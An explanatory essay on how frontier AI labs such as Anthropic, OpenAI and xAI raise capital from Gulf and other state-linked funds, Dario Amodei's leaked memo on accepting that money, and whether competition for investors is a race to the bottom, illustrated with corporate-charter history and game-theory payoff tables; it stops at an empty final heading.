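# Competition for capital among AI labs and the case for government limits on who may fund them

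## How AI labs raise money and which investors are disputed

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. Several spend more on this work than they earn, so they sell stakes to outside investors. Between early 2025 and late 2026, the sums they raised at a time grew from a few billion dollars to more than a hundred billion. Some of the investors are funds owned by foreign states. The most criticized are those of the Persian Gulf monarchies, whose money Anthropic at first refused and later accepted.

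Some people argue that competition for this money justifies regulation. A lab that turns away a large investor on principle has less to spend than rivals that accept the money. Its leaders may still dislike the investor, but they expect to fall behind, so they give in, and the next lab then faces the same pressure. Proponents of regulation call this a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers a standard to keep up with the others until all are worse off by their own judgment. They want a government or a treaty to set a floor, a binding minimum standard for whose money any lab may take. Whether the argument holds depends a good deal on how much money the labs need, who supplies it and what the suppliers get in return.

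### Why a frontier lab needs outside money

A frontier lab's largest expense is computing power, or compute, which means the specialised chips, data centres and electricity it needs to train models and run them for customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. It had spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, or 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. In the first half of 2025 it had spent $2.33 billion, or 201% of revenue. Compute alone therefore exceeded revenue, even before salaries and other costs, and investors covered the difference.

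Labs also need capital because they have to reserve much of their computing capacity years ahead, before they know how much of it customers will use. A lab may have to turn customers away if it reserves too little, or owe money for idle machines if it reserves too much. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had long-term purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, with about half of the spending due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. About $70.7 billion of that was due within twelve months, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, so one year's commitments would have taken all of Anthropic's revenue. This comparison somewhat overstates the burden, since revenue was still rising fast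 and some of the agreements are conditional.

Some labs need outside money more than others. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss (costs in excess of revenue) of $10.9 billion, not counting $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to CNBC's reporting in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Anthropic's operating loss for the same quarter was $567 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, and the company also had a large cash reserve. So in late 2026 OpenAI needed outside money to keep operating at its existing scale, while Anthropic needed it mainly to grow.

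Both companies consider growth necessary. When OpenAI (2026) announced a funding round in March, it argued that more compute leads to better models, which lead to better products, which bring in the revenue to pay for more compute. By that reasoning, a lab that spends less this year will have a worse product and less revenue next year. Mint reported that Goldman Sachs analysts expect even Anthropic to take until 2030 to reach positive free cash flow over a full year, meaning that it brings in more cash than it spends on operations and equipment.

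Google DeepMind and Meta, by contrast, do not have to close a funding round before training their next model, so no investor can delay a model by declining to invest. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta trains its models in-house. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, and they can pay for research and data centres out of that income or borrow against it. State funds can still own part of either company by buying its shares on the stock exchange, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds shares in both.

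AI labs don't divide neatly into self-funded and outside-funded. Google owns 13.7% of Anthropic and Amazon owns 14.7%, according to Asianet Newsable. Both companies also sell computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic, Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, moved partway from outside funding to self-funding in 2026 by merging with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

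### How a funding round works

In an equity round, a company creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors at one price. One or more lead investors usually negotiate that price, and the rest join on similar terms. The share price multiplied by the number of shares gives the company's valuation. A "post-money" valuation includes the cash just raised. The new shares reduce the percentage of the company that each earlier shareholder owns, which is called dilution.

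On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. The new investors' share of the company is the first figure divided by the second:

$30 billion ÷ $380 billion = 7.9%

An investor who owned 10% of Anthropic before the round, and bought nothing in it, owned about 9.2% afterwards.

That 7.9% is the simplest measure of Anthropic's cost of capital, meaning what a company gives up in ownership or interest for each dollar it raises. A higher valuation lowers that cost. Tech.eu's *Anthropic raises $13 billion at $183 billion valuation* (2025) reports that Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025, which means it gave up 5.7% of itself. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at $965 billion and gave up 6.7%, so it collected almost nineteen times as much money for a slightly larger stake. A shareholder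 who sat out all four of Anthropic's private rounds in those fifteen months would have kept about three quarters of their original percentage, leaving aside shares issued for other reasons, but that smaller percentage was worth far more in dollars.

Companies can also borrow through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may swap for shares. Of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on such notes and similar instruments, which had become more valuable to their holders as Anthropic's valuation rose. The charge did not represent cash spent on the business.

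Finally, a company can list on a stock exchange through an initial public offering, or IPO. Anthropic did so in November 2026. The IPO totaled $81.3 billion, and chip and cloud companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside it. A company picks its investors in a private round and has some say over them in an IPO, but once its shares trade on the exchange, it no longer chooses who buys them.

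### The main rounds and their state-linked investors

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, often built from oil revenue or foreign reserves. Several invested in the funding rounds below, as did companies with less direct state backing.

The entries for Anthropic's private rounds, starting with the $13 billion round announced in September 2025, and for OpenAI's March 2026 round follow the companies' own statements. Reporting on the others is patchier. *Anthropic Secures $30 Billion in Historic Funding Round* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 round was worth $40 billion, and The National gives the valuation and MGX's part in it. Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) relied on an unnamed person familiar with the deal, and xAI did not separate debt from equity in the round covered by Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion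 Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026). The stake of Humain, a Saudi AI company, comes from Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's valuation at listing and the details of the latest OpenAI round come from the Financial Times, as cited in Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

| Lab | Date | Amount | Valuation | State-linked investors named |
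|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mar 2025 | $3.5B | $61.5B | none |
| Anthropic | Sept 2025 | $13B | $183B | GIC, Qatar Investment Authority |
| Anthropic | Feb 2026 | $30B | $380B | GIC (led), MGX (co-led), Qatar Investment Authority, Temasek |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65B | $965B | GIC (co-led), MGX, Temasek |
| Anthropic | Nov 2026 (IPO and private sale) | $107.3B | about $1.5T | MGX |
| OpenAI | Mar 2025 | $40B | $300B | MGX |
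| OpenAI | Mar 2026 | $122B committed | $852B | MGX (co-led), Temasek |
| OpenAI | Nov 2026 (still open in December) | up to $20B sought | $1.25T | MGX expected |
| xAI | Sept 2025 | over $10B | $200B | Qatar Investment Authority |
| xAI | Jan 2026 | $20B, possibly part debt | not announced | Qatar Investment Authority, MGX |
| xAI | by June 2026 | not given | not given | Humain |

State-linked money is thus present at all three labs, but companies name their investors without saying how much each one invested. For OpenAI's round of March 2026, the published figures do put an upper limit on the state funds' contribution. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That leaves $12 billion of the $122 billion total. OpenAI raised more than $3 billion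 of this from individuals through banks, so MGX, Temasek and some two dozen other institutions put in less than $9 billion between them. The state funds' share of the round would be larger if some of Amazon's money never arrived, since $35 billion of it depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

MGX's stake in Anthropic also looks small beside those of the technology companies. MGX told Bloomberg that it had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the close of the first day's trading (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). Anthropic was worth somewhat under $1.8 trillion that day, so the stake must have been at least 1% of the company. It was probably larger, since the gain excludes what MGX paid for its shares, but Amazon and Google together hold about 28%.

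OpenAI's latest round suggests, however, that a fund that supplies a small fraction of the money in a good year may be harder to replace when demand is weak. In September 2026 the company sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, and OpenAI lowered both figures. CNBC put the round at $15 billion in mid-November, and at the start of December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was still struggling to complete it at up to $20 billion. The newspaper's sources expected MGX to be among the investors.

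### MGX and the other state investors

MGX is at the centre of the dispute. Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven United Arab Emirates, launched it in 2024 with Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an AI conglomerate, as founding partners. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and SpaceX. It also buys data centres and is planning a large computing campus in France with the AI company Mistral. It has also invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, so companies with a self-funded parent can still have state investors.

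MGX differs from a classic sovereign wealth fund, which invests government money, because it also raises capital from outside institutions. NDTV reported that MGX closed a $49 billion fund in July 2026 with investors from Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America. It plans to spend around $10 billion a year, a third of what Anthropic raised in February 2026.

The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, has backed both Anthropic and xAI. The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, backs Humain. Singapore owns GIC and Temasek. GIC has led one Anthropic round and co-led another, a more prominent role than any Gulf fund has had there, but it has drawn much less criticism. Critics therefore object less to state ownership in general than to particular states.

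Even the term "state-linked" is imprecise. Kingdom Holding, which invested in xAI's September 2025 round, is the company of Al Waleed bin Talal, who belongs to the Saudi ruling family but is not an arm of its government. The pension fund of Ontario's teachers invested in Anthropic that same month, and the investment office of the University of California, a public university, invested in OpenAI in 2026. Public bodies back both of these investors, but few people would class them with MGX.

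### What critics and defenders say

Critics object to Gulf money partly on moral grounds. The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are monarchies that punish dissent, and critics argue that a lab that sells them shares makes their rulers richer and lends them respectability. Critics also fear how governments that already spy on their opponents could use advanced AI and connections at the companies that build it. The chairman of MGX adds to this worry because he both oversees its investments and advises on national security. Semafor notes that Anthropic's early refusal rested on both moral and national security grounds.

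Defenders reply that the Gulf states are partners of the United States and invest much of their money there. MGX plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio into American projects (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*). They add that the Gulf states can wait years for a return. MGX's record with OpenAI partly supports this, since by March 2026 it had added to its first investment five times. The outside institutions in MGX's new fund may be less willing to wait than a government.

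The defenders' strongest point is that these investors do not control the labs, which anyone can check for Anthropic in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so no outside shareholder can outvote them on those matters, however many shares it buys. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. Critics answer that investors can have influence without votes, because a lab that expects to raise more money has a reason not to offend its existing investors. This argument is stronger for OpenAI, which was still looking for investors in December 2026, than for Anthropic, which had just raised over $100 billion.

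## Anthropic's change of position on Gulf money

Anthropic is the usual example in arguments about Gulf money. In 2024 its leaders turned away Saudi investors, but a year later they sought investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, explained the plan in a message to staff that soon leaked. Without claiming the money was harmless, he argued that competition and the lack of a common rule had left Anthropic in a position it had not wanted. Proponents of regulation make a similar argument.

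### The sale of FTX's shares in 2024

The 2024 decision concerned a stake in Anthropic that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling to repay its customers. FTX had bought the stake for $500 million in 2021 and collapsed the following year. By March 2024 the stake amounted to about 8% of Anthropic and was worth more than $1 billion. Anthropic's founders were not running the sale but could reject a buyer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. The Block, citing a CNBC story based on unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money and that its executives cited national security.

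Turning the Saudis away cost Anthropic little because the buyers' money was going to FTX's customers. If Anthropic had refused them in its own funding round, it would have given up cash.

The same sale also brought in a different Gulf government. FTX sold two-thirds of its stake to about two dozen buyers for $880 million, Data Center Dynamics reported. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi and paid $500 million. If every buyer paid the same price, its share works out as follows:

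$500 million ÷ $880 million = 57% of the shares sold

57% × 2/3 = 38% of FTX's whole stake

38% × 8% = about 3% of Anthropic

The 2024 reports mention only Saudi Arabia, and the founders evidently did not use their right of rejection against Abu Dhabi, so Semafor's later statement that Anthropic had initially ruled out the region's money is too broad. One difference between the two at the time was their dealings with China. Abu Dhabi's G42 had recently cut its Chinese ties, while an analyst quoted by GZERO Media said no Saudi firm had yet had to choose whether to do so. This would explain a national security objection to Saudi money alone, though Anthropic's executives may have had other reasons.

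### The leaked message and the investments that followed

In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a Slack message from Amodei to staff. He told them that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar and acknowledged that this would enrich "dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. Less than a year earlier, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had written that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. The new plan did not include Saudi Arabia, and none of the state funds named in Anthropic's later rounds is Saudi, so the 2024 refusal of Saudi money may still stand.

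According to Darasha's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*, the Qatar Investment Authority joined all three of Anthropic's private funding rounds between September 2025 and May 2026.

MGX came in more gradually. Amodei met its representatives on a Middle East tour in October 2025 to discuss more funding, according to ServerNews' *MGX из ОАЭ готова вложить сотни миллионов долларов в Anthropic*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Shortly before the February 2026 round closed, MGX was considering investing several hundred million dollars. Anthropic first hoped to raise $10 billion in that round, doubled its target because of investor demand, and finally raised $30 billion, with MGX as a co-leader.

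The UAE's state news agency, WAM, called this a "follow-on" investment (*Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's first board meeting of 2026*, 2026), so MGX must already have owned Anthropic shares, although it is unclear when it first bought them. MGX invested again in May 2026, when it publicly praised Anthropic's safety research, and in the November listing. A spokesperson then described MGX as one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors. Fitzgerald also names the Abu Dhabi Investment Council as a major backer, so at least three bodies tied to Abu Dhabi have bought into the company since 2024. It is unknown whether ATIC has kept its shares.

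### The argument in six steps

Amodei did not number his reasons. Put in order, and with the implied steps written out, his argument is this:

1. Without Gulf capital, Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.
2. Where no central authority forbids it, AI companies gain an advantage by going further with Gulf governments.
3. The attempt to prevent this for all companies together has failed.
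4. One company's refusal would not repair that failure, and would leave the company at a disadvantage.
5. A narrow, purely financial investment avoids most of the danger.
6. Anthropic may therefore take the money, while still wishing that a common rule had stopped the race.

For the first premise, Amodei put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more", almost thirty times the $3.5 billion Anthropic had raised in its most recent round at that time. He wrote that staying on the frontier without this money would be "substantially harder", but not that it would be impossible. The premise also depends on the date. Before the November 2026 listing, Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, so the company could have filled that offering without MGX.

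The second premise is about what rivals were already doing. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had accompanied President Trump to the Gulf in May 2025, while Anthropic had not taken part (Kurko 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). OpenAI's Stargate data-centre venture already had Emirati backing. Amodei called the result a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained by getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East".

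Commentators disagree about whom Amodei blamed for the failure in the third premise. Tangermann, in *So Much for Ethical AI*, reads the passage as an accusation against the United States. Kurko reads it as a complaint that the industry had no united position. Kurko's reading fits the wording better, because Amodei contrasted a collective failure with Anthropic being "stuck with it as an individual company". The two readings overlap in practice, since the collective measure Anthropic had wanted was a government ban.

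That contrast is also the basis for the fourth premise, which Amodei implied more than he argued. He wrote that Anthropic was at "a significant disadvantage" and had to make up some of it "while remaining less objectionable" than its rivals. He did not discuss whether refusing the money might influence other companies, employees or lawmakers, and critics dispute the premise on that ground.

On the fifth, he wanted the investments to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that the investors would gain no leverage over the company. Investments may not stay purely financial, and he expressed some doubt about this himself.

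The conclusion follows from the five premises only if keeping Anthropic at the frontier is worth the harm of enriching the investors. Anthropic has long defended its place at the frontier by saying that useful safety research requires work on the most capable models. Someone who thinks the world would be no worse off with Anthropic slightly behind could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion.

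### A ban on data centres, not on investors

Anthropic had campaigned for a rule that would have kept very large data centres out of the Middle East but would not have stopped companies from selling shares to Middle Eastern funds. Amodei was therefore not asking for an exception to his own proposal when he sought Gulf investment. The failed measure in his third premise concerned data centres and chips, not investment.

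He treated the two differently because, as he wrote in the leaked message, it was dangerous to hand authoritarian governments essential parts of the AI supply chain. A government can seize a data centre on its own territory and run models on its machines. Shares give it only a claim on the company's value and perhaps some votes. Anthropic's other lobbying fits this concern with hardware. In 2025 it defended strict American limits on chip exports, which brought it into open dispute with Nvidia (Combs, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*).

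Anyone who uses the memo to argue for limits on investors therefore has to show that taking a state's money does enough harm to justify a ban even when no chips change hands, and that labs compete by lowering their standards on investors just as they compete by building in the Gulf. Amodei did not try to show either.

The memo offers some support for this step, because Amodei thought the two issues were connected. He worried that Anthropic might struggle to raise "the largest possible amounts" without agreeing to other requests. If investors attach requests for data centres or technology to their money, a rule on investment would also protect the rule on hardware. Otherwise, a ban on data centres could provide most of the protection on its own.

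Amodei has since proposed binding regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Its public safety measures include compulsory outside testing of powerful models, a government power to block dangerous ones, security standards and prompt reporting of incidents. None of these limits who may own shares in a lab.

### What Amodei conceded and what The Intercept added

Amodei called the enrichment of dictators "a real downside" and said he was "not thrilled about it", but thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. He also conceded that the investors would gain some influence even without formal rights, because the unspoken prospect of their investing in later rounds could give them "some soft power" and make their requests harder to resist. He proposed to refuse any concessions investors asked for and raise as much as possible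 without them, which he thought would still come to many billions.

Amodei also expected accusations of hypocrisy, which he treated mainly as a "comms headache". He complained that the media were always looking for hypocrisy and understood the substance poorly.

The Intercept made the fullest version of that accusation in June 2026, in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*. The month before, Anthropic had published a policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. The paper concentrated on China and did not mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of Anthropic. The Intercept pointed out that the UAE also bans political parties and free speech, that the US State Department had found credible reports of disappearances and arbitrary detention there, and that the research group Freedom House scores the country 18 out of 100 for freedom.

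The Intercept cited research by Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying, linking MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, to the hacking of dissidents and to ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government used for surveillance. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the outlet that Abu Dhabi resembles China in its use of AI surveillance, and that Abu Dhabi's stake in Anthropic made the company's stance against authoritarianism look more cynical than sincere. Anthropic declined to comment.

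This is strong evidence about the investor but weaker evidence about the investment's effects. The Intercept judged that the UAE's stake was probably small and its influence limited, and it reported no case in which MGX had changed a decision at Anthropic. It thought the stake was small because MGX bought in the late rounds of 2026, but that reasoning leaves out ATIC's 2024 purchase and the earlier holding that WAM's account implies. The complaint that Anthropic seldom acknowledged the stake is only partly fair, because the company named MGX in its announcement of the February round.

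The Intercept also found internet address records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set up their systems so that staff could use Claude. The records don't show what anyone does with that access. Selling Claude to Emirati companies would not contradict the leaked message, in which Amodei called commercial business in the region a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models.

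### Whether Anthropic has kept to its limits

Anthropic's publicly known data-centre plans are consistent with Amodei's promise. Aletihad's *AI startup Anthropic announces $50 bn data centre investment* (2025) reports that Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme with the British company Fluidstack in November 2025, and that the first sites are in Texas and New York. OpenAI, by contrast, is working with G42 on a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi.

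But Anthropic also rents a lot of computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) reports that an Amazon data centre in the UAE caught fire during Iranian strikes in March 2026, and that Microsoft is investing $15 billion in the country. It is unclear whether Claude runs on either company's machines there. Using them would not break the letter of Amodei's condition, which was about building, but it would place Anthropic's models on hardware that a Gulf government could seize.

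Amodei's public warnings about such sites have become milder. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that non-democratic governments could in principle take over large data centres on their soil, but he called this "a risk to keep in mind" and ranked it well below the danger from China. His call to stop selling chips and data centres applied to the Chinese Communist Party.

Less is known about enforcement of the usage policy. The Intercept's findings on access don't show whether the policy is enforced, and outsiders can't easily judge Gulf customers' conduct.

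The terms that MGX and Qatar's fund received in the private rounds are not public, so outsiders cannot confirm that their investments were "purely financial". Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the shares meant for ordinary investors carry one vote each, so the shares that MGX bought in the November listing presumably do too. A strictly passive stake would bring no vote, no board seat and no private technical information. However, MGX's votes count for little against the founders' majority, and the soft power that Amodei described does not depend on votes.

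## When competition for capital is a race to the bottom

Amodei called the labs' dealings in the Gulf a "race to the bottom". In such a race, every competitor would rather that all of them kept a standard than that all of them dropped it, but each does better for itself by dropping it, so the standard falls. If AI labs are in this position, a law that binds all of them gives them something they want and can't get separately. Otherwise, the law stops them from doing what they prefer. It may still be a good law, but its defenders have to justify it by the harm it prevents to other people.

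### From company charters to AI labs

The idea of a race to the bottom comes from American company law. A company can get its charter, the legal document that creates it, in one state and do business in another, and it pays fees and taxes to the state that charters it. In the nineteenth century, states commonly limited how much a company could borrow and whether it could own shares in other companies. Then some smaller states relaxed their limits to attract the fees.

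Justice Louis Brandeis described the result of states competing for corporate charters in his 1933 dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down part of a Florida tax on chain stores. New York loosened its corporation law in 1890, after companies had begun to take out charters in New Jersey instead. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric because the company would otherwise have gone to New Jersey, and New York loosened its general corporation law again later that year. Even so, in 1904 the seven largest industrial trusts were all New Jersey companies.

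Writers often credit Brandeis with the phrase "race to the bottom", but it doesn't appear in his account of these events, where he wrote, "The race was one not of diligence, but of laxity." His explanation of why the large states gave way matters more for the labs. He thought they gave up their limits because companies could escape any local limit by incorporating elsewhere, which made insisting futile, and not because the states had come to think the limits undesirable.

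William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of share markets, used the phrase "race to the bottom" in a 1974 article on Delaware. By then Delaware had chartered 40% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange, as Loewenstein recounts in *Delaware as Demon* (2000), and chartering brought in about a quarter of the state's revenue. Cary argued that because managers decide where a company incorporates, Delaware's legislature and courts favoured them at the expense of shareholders, and that Delaware would adjust its law again if another state made managers a better offer. He proposed federal minimum protections for shareholders.

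Ralph Winter, a law professor who later became a federal judge, replied in 1977 that the same competition should improve the law. Investors who think a state's law treats them badly will pay less for shares in that state's companies. Those companies pay more for capital than rivals with better charters, which cuts their profits and pushes their share price down further. A low share price invites a takeover, and the buyer can move the company to a state with better law and raise its value. Managers who want to keep their jobs will choose law that investors like, and states that want charters will supply it.

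Almost fifty years later, scholars still disagree about who was right. *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect* (2017), on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, draws on sixteen years of company filings. Delaware companies appeared to have less debt and a higher market value relative to the cost of their assets. This favours Winter, although better companies may prefer Delaware. Most scholars call the competition a race to the top despite considerable evidence to the contrary, according to *Corporate Charter Competition*, on the same blog.

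Other scholars doubt that the states raced much. Loewenstein points out that hardly any state had tried to copy Delaware's specialised business court, an obvious step for a serious competitor. Rhee (2023), in *The Irrelevance of Delaware Corporate Law*, concludes that "There was never a race for quality." A lax rule and visible competitors are therefore weak evidence of a race to the bottom.

The competitors here are companies rather than governments. Ahdieh (2009) warns against conflating the two kinds of competition in the debate about Delaware, because states and managers compete for different ends. Competition among labs still resembles competition among states in some ways. Labs offer shares where states offered charters, investors choose among labs as managers chose among states, and the standard at risk is a lab's rule about whose money it accepts.

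Winter's correction applies less well to AI labs. It works because bad company law harms shareholders, who also set the share price. Critics of Gulf money worry about Emirati dissidents, who have no such effect on the price of an AI lab. Other investors could value a lab less for having MGX as a shareholder, but there is little sign that they did. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled in the three months after MGX co-led a round.

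Labs also compete for capital less directly than states competed for companies. A company has only one state of incorporation, so when one chose New Jersey, New York lost it. MGX owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and a lab that accepts its money doesn't necessarily leave less for the others. A lab that refuses the money falls behind only because its rivals can outspend it.

### A game between two labs

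Suppose two labs, A and B, each decide whether to accept a disputed investor. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each lab, in its own judgment, counting the money, its position relative to the other lab and its dislike of the investor. A's number comes first.

| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A accepts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither lab gains ground on the other if both refuse the money or both accept it, but if both accept, each has an investor it dislikes and gets 2 instead of 3. A lab that accepts alone can outspend the other, so it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

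If B refuses, A gets 4 by accepting and 3 by refusing. If B accepts, A gets 2 by accepting and 1 by refusing. A does better by accepting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both accept and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The WTO, the body that oversees world trade rules, used one in a 1999 report to describe global warming.

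Promises don't solve the problem. If B promises to refuse and A believes it, A still does better by accepting. A penalty for accepting works if it is larger than 1. Suppose it is 1.5:

If B refuses, A gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 by accepting and 3 by refusing.

If B accepts, A gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by accepting and 1 by refusing.

Refusing is now each lab's best choice whatever the other does, so both refuse, both get 3, and neither pays the penalty. With a penalty of only 0.5, both would still accept and get 1.5 each, which is worse than having no rule. If a lab expects the authorities to catch it only half the time, the penalty has to be above 2 to deter it.

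Real labs raise money repeatedly, which gives them another way to avoid the race to the bottom. Each can refuse the money for as long as the other does and accept it once the other stops. The first lab to accept then gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so the standard can hold without a law if both labs expect many more rounds and can see who the other's investors are. It is unlikely to hold if either lab thinks a single huge round will decide who leads.

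### Two similar cases without a race

Small changes to the numbers produce situations that look much like a race to an outsider. The table gives only one lab's payoff because both labs are in the same position.

| Situation | Both refuse | It accepts alone | It refuses alone | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Refusal costs almost nothing | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
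| Each prefers to refuse if the other does | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |

A lab loses almost nothing by refusing an investor when others will readily replace the money. It doesn't fall behind, and each deal with the disputed investor only leaves both labs half a point worse off, because both dislike having that investor in the industry. Each lab therefore does better by refusing, whatever the other does, and if it accepts anyway, competition didn't force it to. Anthropic was close to this position in 2024, when it turned the Saudis away from FTX's shares and gave up no cash, and again at its listing in November 2026, when investors ordered far more shares than it was selling. MGX did buy shares at the listing, but it was already a large shareholder, so turning it away would have achieved less.

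The last row differs from the race in a single number. A lab that accepts alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, so it would sooner refuse as long as its rival refuses too, but it doesn't want to be the only one without the money. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It can settle with both labs refusing or with both accepting, and each lab's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to refuse. Call that probability *p*:

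Refusing gives 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*.

Accepting gives 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*.

Refusing is better when *p* is above two thirds, so a credible assurance is enough. An example is a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, with a published list of shareholders that lets rivals check it. No penalty is necessary, though a small one would help. A penalty of 0.5, which was useless in the race, lowers the confidence each lab needs from two thirds to one third.

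Outsiders can't easily tell an assurance game from a race to the bottom by watching what labs do, because in both a lab accepts the money once its rivals have. Anthropic's conduct in 2025 fits either one, since OpenAI already had Emirati backing. The two games differ in what a lab would do if all its rivals refused, a choice Anthropic no longer faced. If labs would then refuse too, the industry could manage with a believable agreement, but if they would accept anyway, it needs a law with penalties.

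### What a true race requires

Competition for investors is a race to the bottom only under four conditions. Keeping the standard must require a lab to give up something it needs. Rivals must be able to undercut the standard by taking the money the lab turned down or similar money. The loss from dropping the standard must fall on all the labs together or on outsiders, because a lab that bore it all would have enough reason to keep the standard. Finally, a lab that holds out alone must fall so far behind that it can't continue.

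The third condition separates a race to the bottom from ordinary competition. Two labs that cut the price of their models may both wish that neither had, and their payoffs could be exactly those in the first table. But few people would want a law to keep prices up, since customers gain what the labs lose and a legal price floor would work like a cartel. Anyone who calls the competition for Gulf money a race to the bottom therefore has to count what outsiders gain from it as well as what they lose. Extra capital may bring customers better models, and critics have to show that the harm from enriching an autocratic government and giving it influence outweighs that benefit.

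Standards can also stay low without falling. *Stuck In the Mud?* (1997), a paper on trade and the environment, proposes that where countries don't cooperate effectively, global competition slows improvements in environmental policy rather than driving it downwards. Gareth Porter made a similar argument in 1999 about industrialising countries, which he called "stuck at the bottom". In *The Environment and Globalization*, Frankel (2003) surveyed the research and found little evidence that openness to trade, on average across countries, undermines environmental regulation through a race to the bottom. That finding would be consistent with standards being stuck, because an average would not reveal rules that governments might have tightened if they had faced less competition.

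The labs' standards on investors look partly stuck in this sense. OpenAI and xAI are not known to have turned Gulf money away before they took it, so their standards may never have fallen. Anthropic did have a standard, and lowered it most of the way to its rivals' level. One lab's retreat is weak evidence of a general decline, although a floor could be as useful for raising low standards as for stopping a fall.

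Sometimes competition pushes standards up. The political scientist David Vogel called one version of this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers met the limits to keep California's buyers. Having paid for the cleaner technology, they had less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere, and other states adopted California's limits. The effect depends on the stricter party having something others want, in this case a very large car market. A lab that refuses an investor gives its rivals no similar reason to follow unless customers, staff or other investors reward it for refusing.

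### Three test cases

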